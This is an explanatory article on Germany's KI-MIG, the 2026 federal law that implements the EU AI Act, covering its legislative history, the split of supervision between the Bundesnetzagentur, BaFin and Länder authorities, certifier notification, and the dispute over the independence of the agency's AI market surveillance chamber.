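# Germany's KI-MIG: the law that puts the EU AI Act into effect through the Bundesnetzagentur

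## What the EU AI Act requires of Germany, and how the law was made

The KI-MIG is the German federal law that puts the EU AI Act into effect. It names the authorities that enforce the Act in Germany and sets out how they cooperate, support companies and impose fines. KI-MIG stands for KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz (AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act). The central role goes to the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates energy, telecoms, post and rail. The Bundesgesetzblatt (Federal Law Gazette) published the authoritative text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July 2026, and the law took effect the next day.

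The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments do not have to copy it into national law. Companies in Germany therefore take their duties from the Act. When the federal government introduced the KI-MIG, it said the law creates no new obligations for businesses or citizens.

### Why a directly applicable regulation still needs a German law

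Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to set up or name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and it can order changes or a withdrawal. A notifying authority authorises the bodies that may certify AI systems and reports them to the European Commission. One market surveillance authority must also act as the single point of contact for the public and for the EU. Member states had to make these arrangements by 2 August 2025. Article 99 leaves the rules on penalties to the states, within the Act's limits. Section 1 of the KI-MIG refers to these two articles and adds measures to promote innovation.

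German constitutional law gives further reasons. Germany's 16 federal states (Länder) carry out much federal and EU law through their own authorities, so the legislature has to decide which tasks go to them and which to the federation. Inspections of a company's premises also affect the inviolability of the home, a right that German courts extend to business premises. The constitution lets a statute restrict such a right only if the statute names it, as section 11 of the KI-MIG does.

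The rules the authorities enforce depend on the risk a system poses. The Act bans some practices outright, such as building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or surveillance footage.

High-risk systems are legal but carry strict duties: their providers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. A system can enter this category through either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws, on medical devices, radio equipment and cableways among other things. AI that is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, can count as high-risk. Annex III lists eight sensitive fields of use:

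- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these fields can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

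Transparency duties apply to certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it.

The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is their main supervisor. The KI-MIG applies only to AI systems. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the report of the committee in charge of the bill, lists the German authorities' tasks as the chapters on prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency, and monitoring after a system reaches the market. It does not list the chapter on general-purpose models, so the German law does not govern frontier models as such. A German authority can step in when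 a company builds such a model into, say, a tool that ranks job applicants, because that tool is an AI system with a use listed in Annex III.

### From KIMÜG to KI-MIG

The economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz) and the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) wrote the first draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, in late 2024. They called the planned law the KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz, or KIMÜG. The draft already had much of the later law's structure, including the Bundesnetzagentur as the default authority and a special chamber within it for sensitive state uses of AI. The two ministries had not yet agreed how to share the agency's extra costs, and they wrote "x:y" as a placeholder for the split.

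The coalition behind the draft, made up of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP, collapsed in November 2024 and never passed it into law. Voters elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025, and the conservative CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a government under Friedrich Merz. Its new ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, under Karsten Wildberger, took over the AI law.

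The draft from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and uses the new name KI-MIG. The law's title now included the promotion of innovation, but this changed the emphasis more than the substance. The KIMÜG draft already had a part on innovation, with a regulatory sandbox in which companies could test AI systems under an authority's guidance.

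By then Germany was 40 days past the EU deadline, and in the end it was almost a year late. The delay meant that no German statute gave an authority the task of enforcing the Act's prohibitions, which had applied since 2 February 2025.

The ministry submitted its bill to the cabinet on 6 February 2026. The ministry's state secretary, Richter (2026), later had to send replacement pages because one reference to the AI Act lacked the regulation's designation. On 13 February, the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber where the Länder governments sit.

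The Bundesrat normally comments on a government bill before the Bundestag receives it. The government marked this bill as particularly urgent, which allowed it to send the bill to the Bundestag after three weeks without waiting for the comments. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), went to the Bundestag on 9 March. The Bundestag held the first reading on 20 March, and the lead committee heard experts on 23 March, four days before the Bundesrat commented.

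Ten experts attended the hearing. Three ran federal authorities with a direct stake in the outcome: Klaus Müller of the Bundesnetzagentur, Claudia Plattner of the Federal Office for Information Security, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. The others came from the consumer federation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the industry associations Bitkom and KI-Bundesverband, the appliedAI Institute and two academic institutions.

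In its opinion of 27 March, the Bundesrat (2026) asked the federation to take over work from the Länder. It proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur also supervise AI in regulated products, and that the Länder be free to transfer further tasks to federal authorities by treaty. It warned that parallel structures would compete for scarce specialists and might reach conflicting decisions. It also doubted whether the special chamber was compatible with EU law. The Bundesregierung (2026) forwarded the opinion to the Bundestag with its reply on 1 April.

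### The parties' positions and the Bundestag vote

The lead committee finished its work on 10 June. It adopted a package of amendments from the coalition parties, which:

- obliges the government to evaluate the new structure after 18 months and again after three years;
- creates a non-public register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure;
- provides for a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities;
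- lets the agency's Coordination and Competence Centre offer training and guidance on its own initiative.

The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and Die Linke abstained. The Deutscher Bundestag published each group's reasons in the committee report:

| Party | Vote in committee | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | For | The bill pools expertise in existing structures instead of inventing new bureaucracy. |
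| SPD (centre-left) | For | The amendments bring an earlier evaluation and regular consultation of civil society and researchers. |
| AfD (far right) | Against | The bill creates a bloated bureaucracy and scatters responsibility across federal and Länder authorities. |
| Greens | Against | Supervision remains too weak, with too few resources, unclear responsibilities and no truly independent control. |
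| Die Linke (left) | Abstained | The new structures are overdue, but the agency's leadership also runs the chamber, which probably breaches the Act's independence requirement. |

The two opposing parties wanted very different laws. The Greens had made 21 demands, including a properly independent chamber and binding time limits for handling complaints. The coalition and the AfD voted them down. Die Linke supported the Greens' demands and also voted for the coalition's amendments, but not for the bill as a whole.

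The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June. It also adopted a resolution, *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), which asks the government to review regularly how useful the agency's advice is. Members also endorsed the goal of a "one-stop shop" for AI supervision, as far as Germany's federal system permits. That was close to what the Länder had asked for in March, but such a resolution does not bind the government.

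### Did the Bundesrat consent?

The Länder had one more chance to change the law. On 26 June the Bundesrat's committee for digital affairs recommended seeking a fundamental revision through the mediation committee, a joint body of both chambers that negotiates changes to laws the Bundestag has already passed. The digital affairs committee objected in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) that the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise only the federal side, while the Länder would have to organise supervision in a far larger field.

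On 10 July the full Bundesrat (2026) went against this advice and decided not to call the mediation committee. Bremen's *Beschlüsse der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026) shows that the city-state abstained, although its government had left its representatives free to support the call. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote in the Bundesrat, because a motion needs a majority of all the chamber's votes.

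Some reports wrongly described this outcome as approval. Pappelbaum (2026), in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, correctly noted that the call for mediation had failed but also wrote that the Bundesrat had given its "Zustimmung" (consent). In German constitutional law, that term applies to federal laws that fail unless the Bundesrat votes for them, and the formula at the head of such a law mentions the Bundesrat's consent. The KI-MIG's formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt mentions only the Bundestag. The law ends with the standard sentence for laws that need no consent, which confirms only that the Bundesrat's constitutional rights have been respected.

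The Bundesrat can demand mediation on a law of this type and then lodge an objection, which the Bundestag can override. It did not demand mediation, so the law passed. The Länder governments never formally approved the division of labour they had criticised in March, but they chose not to delay the law.

Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier signed the law on 22 July. It took effect on 29 July, and the Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role that day, according to the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026).

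### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that now apply

While the Bundestag was debating the bill, the EU was changing the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Denis Glismann and Köver, 2026) reported that the deal would loosen duties for industry, delay them considerably, and ban AI applications that make sexualised deepfakes. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026, according to its voting record, *Abstimmungsergebnis* (Rat der Europäischen Union, 2026).

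The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which covers products whose AI requirements come mainly through their own sectoral rules. The KI-MIG ties the duties of product authorities to Section A, so the machinery authorities would have lost their claim to help from the Coordination and Competence Centre. The lead committee added them back on 10 June, before the EU had finished the Omnibus, on the basis of a text that the Council had approved in principle. The machinery authorities will probably need the help, because the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

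The postponement matters more for most companies. Under the original timetable, the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in Annex I products a year later. The Commission's proposal named new latest dates:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Latest start in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
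| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are from the proposal. The binding dates are in the adopted regulation, and companies should take their deadlines from the EU's Official Journal.

The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, four days after the KI-MIG took effect, still held for the provisions that the Omnibus did not change. German authorities thus became responsible for high-risk systems before the main duties for those systems applied. In the meantime, they can mainly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties. The Commission had proposed easing the transparency duties too, by giving existing systems extra time to start marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

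## Which authority supervises which AI system

Section 2 of the KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for the AI Act unless the law names another body. The government explained in its bill that this default mainly covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as software for hiring staff. Most of these fields had no comparable supervisor before.

Each authority enforces all the relevant parts of the AI Act within its own field, including the prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties. It can also check whether a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk. The Bundestag's lead committee added that the task includes enforcing a person's right to an explanation of a decision made about them using certain high-risk systems.

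### The exceptions to the default

Authorities that already supervise a product under the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act also supervise its AI, if the AI system is the product itself or a safety component of it. Article 74 makes this the default but lets member states choose another authority, which Germany did not do.

BaFin, the federal financial regulator, supervises AI systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The Bundesgesetzblatt lists 25 types of institution to which this applies, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. BaFin is also responsible for these systems at banks that the European Central Bank supervises, because the AI Act gives the central bank no market surveillance tasks.

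Each Land decides by its own law which authority supervises its public bodies, including municipalities. The government reasoned that the Länder are states in their own right, so a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies. This exception takes precedence over the jurisdiction of the special chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, so a Land's police force is also supervised by a Land authority, which must meet the AI Act's stricter independence requirements.

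The Länder also determine who supervises media companies that use AI for journalism or advertising. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, these authorities should be at a distance from the state to protect media freedom. Deutsche Welle, the broadcaster established under federal law, keeps its own system of supervision.

Federal tax authorities remain under the Bundesnetzagentur's supervision. The agency can investigate a suspected breach on its own, but section 2(7) requires it to obtain the finance ministry's agreement before it takes enforcement action. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline. If the two do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

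The government justified this with the special constitutional position of the federal tax administration. The ministry may therefore have to judge an authority that already reports to it. The bill's explanatory memorandum requires the ministry to act independently and impartially in such a case, but section 2(7) creates no separate body to ensure this.

### What changed between the drafts

The default rule and the role of the product authorities stayed the same from the first draft to the final law. Most of the other responsibilities changed:

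| Field | Draft of late 2024 | Draft of September 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default supervisor | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products in Annex I Section A | Existing product authorities | Existing product authorities | Existing product authorities |
| Finance | Existing financial supervisors | BaFin, for high-risk systems | BaFin, for all AI systems directly connected with regulated activity |
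| Länder public bodies | No exception | No exception | Authorities under Länder law |
| Media | Existing Länder powers unaffected | No exception | Authorities under Länder law |
| General notifying authority | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur | None |

The Bundesrat noted in March 2026 that the 2026 bill was the first version to give the Länder the task of supervising their own public bodies. Neither the economics and justice ministries' draft nor the later one from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung made an exception for these bodies where it named the responsible authorities. On that wording, the Bundesnetzagentur would have supervised a city administration's AI. By 2026 the government had serious constitutional doubts about that arrangement.

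### Eight cases

| Case | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin | Direct connection with lending |
| The same bank's recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur | No direct connection with a financial activity |
| An insurance broker's AI system | Bundesnetzagentur | Special rule for brokers |
| An AI medical device | The existing medical device authority | Product in Annex I Section A |
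| A machine with AI | The machinery authority, under machinery law | Machinery is now in Section B |
| A city's chatbot | An authority under Länder law | A city is a Länder public body |
| A newspaper's AI for writing articles | An authority under Länder law | Journalistic purpose |
| Tax software shared by all Länder | Each Land's own authority | Länder tax offices are Länder public bodies |

The two bank cases depend on the word "direct", which the Bundesrat wanted to delete. It pointed out that banks use AI in many places, from chatbots to internal risk management, and that banks and authorities would constantly have to ask whether the word applies to a given system. It also cited recital 158 of the AI Act, which gives the existing rules on banks' risk management as a reason for involving financial supervisors.

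The Bundesregierung replied that Article 74 itself requires a direct connection. Without that limit, BaFin would have to build expertise far outside its core task. The government expected practice to settle borderline cases quickly, but its two examples, credit scoring and recruitment, are easy. It did not say who supervises a bank's internal risk management tool. This probably matters less than the Bundesrat feared, because Annex III does not list internal risk management as a high-risk use and few of the Act's duties would apply to such a tool.

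In June, the Bundestag committee added an explicit rule for insurance brokers and several other financial intermediaries. Without it, the authorities that oversee these businesses might also have had to supervise the AI that the businesses use. An insurer and the broker who sells its policies now have different AI supervisors, even if they use the same software.

It is less clear which authority supervises the machine. Section 2 makes product authorities responsible only for Section A products, and the Digital Omnibus has moved machinery to Section B. The machinery authorities still supervise the machine under the EU's Machinery Regulation, including any AI requirements that the Commission adds to it. If a duty in the AI Act still applies directly to the machine, the wording of section 2 suggests that the Bundesnetzagentur enforces it. The bill's explanatory memorandum suggests a different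 answer, because the government expected sectoral authorities to take on AI tasks for Section B products, such as motor vehicles, once the EU had passed suitable rules, but section 2 contains no clause to that effect.

A city's chatbot can also involve more than one authority. Section 2(6) applies when a public body puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. But the software is often developed by a private company, which, as the provider, has its own transparency duty under the AI Act. The subsection has no separate rule for such a provider, so one plausible reading is that the Länder authority supervises the city and the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the company.

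The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill describes such a split for the media. If a newspaper uses a widely available text tool to write articles, the Länder authority supervises that use. Under the other rules, the Bundesnetzagentur normally supervises the tool's provider, unless the provider itself acts for journalistic purposes. The Bundesnetzagentur also supervises the newspaper's recruitment software, since hiring is neither journalism nor advertising.

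The Länder develop their tax software jointly in a programme called KONSENS, in which one Land writes a program and all the others use it. Up to 16 authorities could therefore assess the same program and reach different results. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the developing tax office should decide for everyone, as long as the other Länder adopt the software unchanged. It took this model from a data protection rule in the tax code. The government promised to examine the idea, but the enacted law does not contain it.

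The Bundesrat also failed to limit supervisors to examining the software's architecture and keep them away from real taxpayers' data. Section 11 obliges tax offices to disclose protected data if the supervisor explains why it needs them.

### Who authorises the certifiers

Notification, which is separate from market surveillance, covers the authorisation of organisations that certify some AI systems before they go on the market. An authorisation takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor another member state objects.

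The government described the Bundesnetzagentur as a notifying authority, both in the reasons for its bill and in its reply to the Bundesrat. Section 3 does not give it that general role. The description fits the two earlier drafts, which did, so it may be a remnant of them. Under the enacted law, the responsibilities are as follows:

- **Products in Annex I Section A:** the bodies that already authorise certifiers for these products do so for AI as well. For medical devices, this is the ZLG, a joint health protection office of the Länder.
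- **Cableways:** the Länder choose the authority. Bavaria's building ministry already authorises cableway certifiers for the whole country, but it does so on the federation's behalf, so the general rule for products does not cover it.
- **Biometric systems:** the task goes to the market surveillance authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does the job.

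DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, assesses whether the certifiers of biometric systems are competent and monitors their work. For certifiers of products, the bodies that already do this keep the role, including DAkkS in some sectors. The 2024 draft had given DAkkS this role more generally.

The Bundesrat considered it a gap that section 3 names no notifying authority for the Annex III uses other than biometrics. The government answered that none is necessary, because the AI Act requires an outside certifier only in certain cases and otherwise lets providers assess their own systems. Companies that want a voluntary outside check can use a certifier that has not been officially notified. The Bundesrat also suggested that the Bundesnetzagentur handle notification for products for the first twelve months. The government rejected this because a temporary arrangement would not create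 legal certainty.

The Bundesnetzagentur itself acts as the certifier when police, immigration or asylum authorities want to put certain high-risk systems into service, because the AI Act gives that role to the market surveillance authority. The agency needs no separate authorisation for this.

The Cyber Resilience Act authority also takes part in market surveillance. Under section 10, it informs the responsible AI supervisor when it suspects that a high-risk system does not meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI supervisor then considers whether to act and reports the result back. The Bundesnetzagentur and the Cyber Resilience Act authority draw up common guidelines so that they don't have to devise their own tests for each case. BaFin writes separate guidelines for its field, with the agreement of both. The BSI again acts as the Cyber Resilience Act authority until Germany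 has named one.

### Why the Länder wanted central supervision

The government calls its arrangement a hybrid model, in which existing authorities keep their sectors and the Bundesnetzagentur covers the rest. The Bundesrat considered the principle of "one authority, one product" a mistake here. It wanted the federation to use the option in Article 74 of the AI Act to give the Bundesnetzagentur the regulated products too. It also reminded the government that the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had agreed in December 2025 to bundle complex administrative tasks and named the act as a suitable example.

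The government's main reply was that nobody can assess the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it. A single authority should therefore judge both the AI and the product, such as a toy or medical device. Companies would also keep the contact they already know. The government said the affected industries had widely asked for this.

For the same reason, product authorities also enforce the AI Act's prohibitions. The government wanted each company to deal with one authority for all the AI rules on its product. The Bundesrat had objected that the Länder would need more expertise for this, and had asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to handle all the prohibitions.

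This is a good argument for regulated products, but it does not apply to city administrations or police forces, which have no existing product supervisor. The Bundesrat warned that different authorities could assess the same police system differently, and that delays could hamper police work. The government acknowledged the risk and called for close coordination, but ruled out federal supervision of Länder bodies on constitutional grounds.

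The government also considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty between the federation and the Länder. It rejected this mainly because the process could not have finished before the EU deadline. The bill reached the Bundestag seven months after that deadline.

Money was a further point of dispute. The government estimated the one-off cost for all the Länder and their municipalities at 28,000 euros, which is 1,750 euros per Land. The Bundesrat replied that this did not reflect reality, because the Länder would have to adapt IT systems and hire staff. The government did expect much higher running costs:

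| | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federation | €4,048,000 | €15,898,000 |
| Länder and municipalities | €28,000 | €33,099,000 |

The figures for the Länder are projected from a survey of Länder that together carry out 76.5% of all Länder market surveillance. The Bundesrat objected that the survey's deadlines had been too short for a valid estimate. The survey's first round took place in October 2025, a month after a draft that did not yet give the Länder the task of supervising their own public bodies. The government saw no concrete evidence that the estimate was wrong. It also refused to reimburse the Länder, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

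### A coordination centre that cannot give orders

To reduce the risk of fragmentation, the law provides for a Coordination and Competence Centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. Under section 5, other authorities can ask it for expert help with complex decisions. It also coordinates their work and promotes uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector, such as what counts as an AI system. The government expects the centre to rely partly on outside experts at first, because the agency's staff often lack specialised knowledge of particular AI fields.

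The Centre can advise Länder authorities but cannot decide for them. The government cited the constitutional ban on mixed administration, which limits how far federal and Länder authorities may share decisions. The Centre's testing recommendations are not binding either.

Section 5 also allows the Centre to set up a federal-Länder committee on AI, where the supervisors are to discuss real cases and work towards a common approach. Its results are again not binding. According to the SPD, the committee was a response to problems that authorities and companies found when they tested the planned rules in practice. The law does not list the finance ministry as a member, even though the ministry can take over cases against federal tax authorities.

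The Bundesrat had asked for a stronger arrangement, "one checks for all", in which authorities would recognise each other's assessments and the Centre would examine whether to make this compulsory. The government declined, so a company or public body that disagrees with one authority's interpretation cannot ask the Centre to overrule it.

### How the Länder can organise their part

The Länder can use their existing authorities for regulated products, but each Land must decide under its own law who supervises its public bodies. The Bundesrat asked for at least twelve months to prepare. The government refused because the default rule would have made the Bundesnetzagentur the supervisor of Länder bodies during that time, which it considered constitutionally doubtful even as a temporary solution. The Länder have therefore been responsible for supervising their own bodies since the law took effect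 on 29 July 2026.

The KI-MIG gives a Land no explicit legal basis for handing this task to the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesrat proposed a treaty clause, which the government agreed to examine, but the enacted law does not include it. A Land that wants a federal solution would need another legal basis and would have to answer the government's constitutional objection. The Bundesrat also raised the idea of adding to the constitution's provisions on joint tasks of the federation and the Länder.

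The Länder might also cooperate with one another. The government had not reached a final view on whether one Land could carry out binding checks for others, and regarded this as mainly a matter of Länder law. Each Land may also choose to name a single contact point for the Centre.

Companies and citizens can find the responsible authority on the Bundesnetzagentur's website. Section 6 requires the agency to publish the names, tasks and contact addresses of all market surveillance and notifying authorities there, and the authorities must report any changes without delay.

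## Independent supervision and the role of the data protection authorities

When the police use AI to identify a suspect, both the user and the supervisor are part of the state. The AI Act therefore has stricter rules on who may supervise such systems. Article 74(8) covers two groups of high-risk systems:

- biometric systems, if someone uses them for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy;
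- all other systems that Annex III lists under law enforcement, migration and border control, or justice and democratic processes.

A member state can have these systems supervised by its data protection authorities or by "any other authority" that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680. That directive governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data, and the conditions are meant to keep their supervisors independent. In either case, supervision must not interfere with courts in their judicial work.

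### The conditions for independence

The directive's main conditions are:

- A parliament, government, head of state or independent body appoints the members in a transparent procedure. They need suitable qualifications and experience, particularly in data protection.
- Their term lasts at least four years.
- A member can lose the post early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the job.
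- The members neither seek nor accept instructions, and they take no incompatible second job.
- The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members.
- The authority has enough resources and a separate public annual budget, which may be part of the overall state budget.

### The German chamber

Germany chose the second option for federal bodies. Section 4 of the KI-MIG sets up an AI market surveillance chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur. Its three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks ties.

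The chamber has an office and can use the agency's staff and equipment. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it. The chamber acts "completely independently" and may not take instructions from anyone.

In the bill it sent to the Bundestag, the government said it had modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers the agency already has under other laws. It wanted senior members because the systems can affect important rights. The chamber handles the whole procedure, so it can open a case on its own initiative.

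The chamber takes no instructions, so it is not subject to the usual democratic control through a minister. To compensate, it must report to the Bundestag every year. The first report, for 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. It will cover only about five months, all before the main duties for high-risk systems apply.

The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed the chamber. The association expected a specialised supervisor to apply the rules uniformly and give companies legal certainty.

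### One facial recognition system, two police forces

Suppose the Federal Police use software that compares faces in recorded footage from railway stations with photos of wanted people. This is a biometric system for law enforcement, so the chamber supervises it. Once the high-risk duties apply, the chamber can check whether the provider tested and documented the software properly, and whether the police have trained staff to oversee it.

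If the chamber finds a breach, section 9(3) requires it to inform the interior ministry, which oversees the Federal Police, and give the ministry a chance to comment before taking measures. Supervisors can skip this step in an emergency with most public bodies, but not with law enforcement authorities such as the Federal Police. The ministry cannot veto the measure. The chamber cannot fine the police, because the KI-MIG rules out fines against public bodies.

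The chamber also may not decide whether the police were allowed to search for a particular person, though it can check whether they documented the search. Section 4(5) excludes the AI Act's requirements for ordering and carrying out individual uses of such systems from the chamber's remit. The government argued that courts can already review these decisions, and it wanted to avoid contradictory rulings.

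Access to secret information is limited too. Section 11(5) bars supervisors from collecting classified data or data that would expose a source, unless their work requires it in an individual case. Under Recital 159 of the AI Act, supervisors in these fields should have access to all the personal data that a system processes.

If Bavaria's police used the same software, the chamber would have no jurisdiction over them, because each Land decides who supervises its own public bodies. Bavaria must still comply with Article 74(8), which it could do by naming its data protection authority or another equally independent body. The Bavarian supervisor might then object to software that the chamber considers lawful, and neither could overrule the other.

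It is unclear whether Bavaria's interior ministry would have the same right to comment. The wording of section 9(3) includes Länder bodies, but the government's explanation of the bill says the right does not extend to the authorities that oversee them.

### The case against the chamber

Critics argue that the chamber breaches EU law. They and the government agree that Article 74(8) allows only two kinds of supervisor, a data protection authority or "any other authority" that meets the directive's conditions. The chamber is not a data protection authority, so it is lawful only if it is the second kind.

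The joint conference of the federal and Länder data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), disputes that it can count as one. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) argues that the phrase covers only bodies that already supervise data protection under the directive. In the DSK's view, the EU wanted to accommodate states that have a separate authority for this work. The DSK pointed to recital 159, which mentions powers the directive has already given to the supervisors. It also said lawmakers agreed to exceptions from the ban on live facial recognition by the police only because they expected suitable supervision.

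This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 74(8), whose first option already includes data protection authorities under the directive. If "any other authority" meant only these bodies, the second option would add nothing. The recital also supports this reading less than it seems to, because its last sentence mentions national data protection authorities separately, which suggests that the AI supervisor can be a different body.

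Other critics accept that a state can name a new body but doubt that this one is independent enough. In March 2026, the Bundesrat asked the government to check its independence again and consider involving the data protection authorities. It warned that a chamber made up of the agency's own leadership might not meet Articles 41 to 44, and wanted to avoid infringement proceedings by the Commission. Die Linke also objected to the overlap between the agency's leadership and the chamber.

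The Greens wanted to place the chamber in an independent office, following the German rules for supervising online platforms. According to the Bundestag's committee report, they also wanted the government to examine whether one body at a distance from the state could supervise several EU digital laws. The committee rejected their motion, and the coalition's amendments left section 4 unchanged.

*Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2026) presents the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's case to the Bundestag hearing. It compares the chamber with the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI), who is elected by the Bundestag and has her own section in the federal budget. The Bundesnetzagentur's advisory council only proposes the agency's president and vice-presidents, and the government makes the final decision. The paper also questions the chamber members'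 expertise, since one vice-president is responsible only for energy.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Center, a German service that provides journalists with scientific expertise, also said the chamber may violate EU law. The BfDI did not make that claim in her statement for the hearing.

### Does the government's answer hold?

The government interprets the word "authority" broadly. It sees no problem with placing an independent body inside an existing institution, as long as nobody can supervise the body or give it instructions. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government said that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber meets Articles 41 to 44. It gave no further reasons in the reply, but the bill's explanatory memorandum addresses some of the conditions.

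| Condition | German arrangement | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Federal President appoints the members after the government has chosen them | None obvious, since the directive allows appointment by a government or head of state |
| Qualifications | Section 4 sets no requirements | No guarantee of experience in data protection or AI |
| Term and dismissal | The government refers to the law on the agency for terms of office | Its explanation does not address dismissal |
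| No instructions | Section 4(3) rules them out | The members also run the agency, which belongs to a ministry's portfolio |
| Own staff | Staff answer only to the chamber while they work for it | They are the agency's employees, and section 4 does not let the chamber choose them |
| Own budget | The chamber can use the agency's resources | Section 4 provides no separate budget |

The complaint about appointments is weak because the directive allows a government to choose the members of an independent authority, even if election by parliament would make them more independent of the government.

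The lack of a separate budget is a more serious problem. The chamber's members control the agency's resources, so they can probably give the chamber what it needs. But they must weigh those needs against the agency's other tasks, and the agency depends on the government for its funding. The directive requires a separate budget to reduce this kind of dependence.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "complete independence" strictly. In 2012 it ruled against Austria over its data protection commission, although Austrian law protected the commission's members from instructions. The commission's managing member was an official supervised by the Federal Chancellery, and its office was part of the Chancellery. The German chamber is better protected, because its staff answer only to its members. But the ruling shows that a ban on instructions does not ensure complete independence if a body's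 organisational ties make it dependent.

The government is probably right that Germany could create a new authority for these systems, but it has not shown that this chamber meets every condition. The Commission could bring the question before the Court of Justice through infringement proceedings. A company could also challenge one of the chamber's orders in a German court, which could then ask the Court of Justice to interpret Article 74(8).

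### What the data protection authorities wanted

The government decided against the data protection authorities because it feared unclear responsibilities, conflicting interpretations and competition for scarce AI specialists. It also said that these authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation.

The Datenschutzkonferenz answered that its members already supervise the same police systems under data protection law, and that adding the Bundesnetzagentur would create the duplicate structures the government wanted to avoid. This argument is strong for police systems, where the chamber has no earlier experience. It is weaker for the technical tests that the AI Act requires, which differ from a data protection review.

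The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) called the government's remark about product regulation a problematic generalisation. The AI Act uses the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for the most sensitive systems. The BfDI emphasised cooperation more than who runs the chamber. She proposed that data protection authorities write binding guidelines for simple cases and that AI supervisors be required to consult them on complex ones.

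The authorities got only part of what they wanted:

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervision of the systems in Article 74(8) | Refused for federal bodies; each Land can choose its data protection authority |
| No federal supervision of Länder bodies | Adopted in the 2026 bill |
| A binding final say on data protection questions | Not in the KI-MIG |
| Binding guidelines for AI supervisors | Not adopted |
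| Express responsibility for Article 10(5) of the AI Act | Not adopted |
| An explicit right to run their own data protection sandboxes | Not adopted |

The conference made its demand about Länder bodies in response to the September 2025 draft. It argued that the federation could not base supervision of these bodies on its power to regulate the economy. A police force that uses AI for its own work does not take part in a market, and the Länder are responsible for police law.

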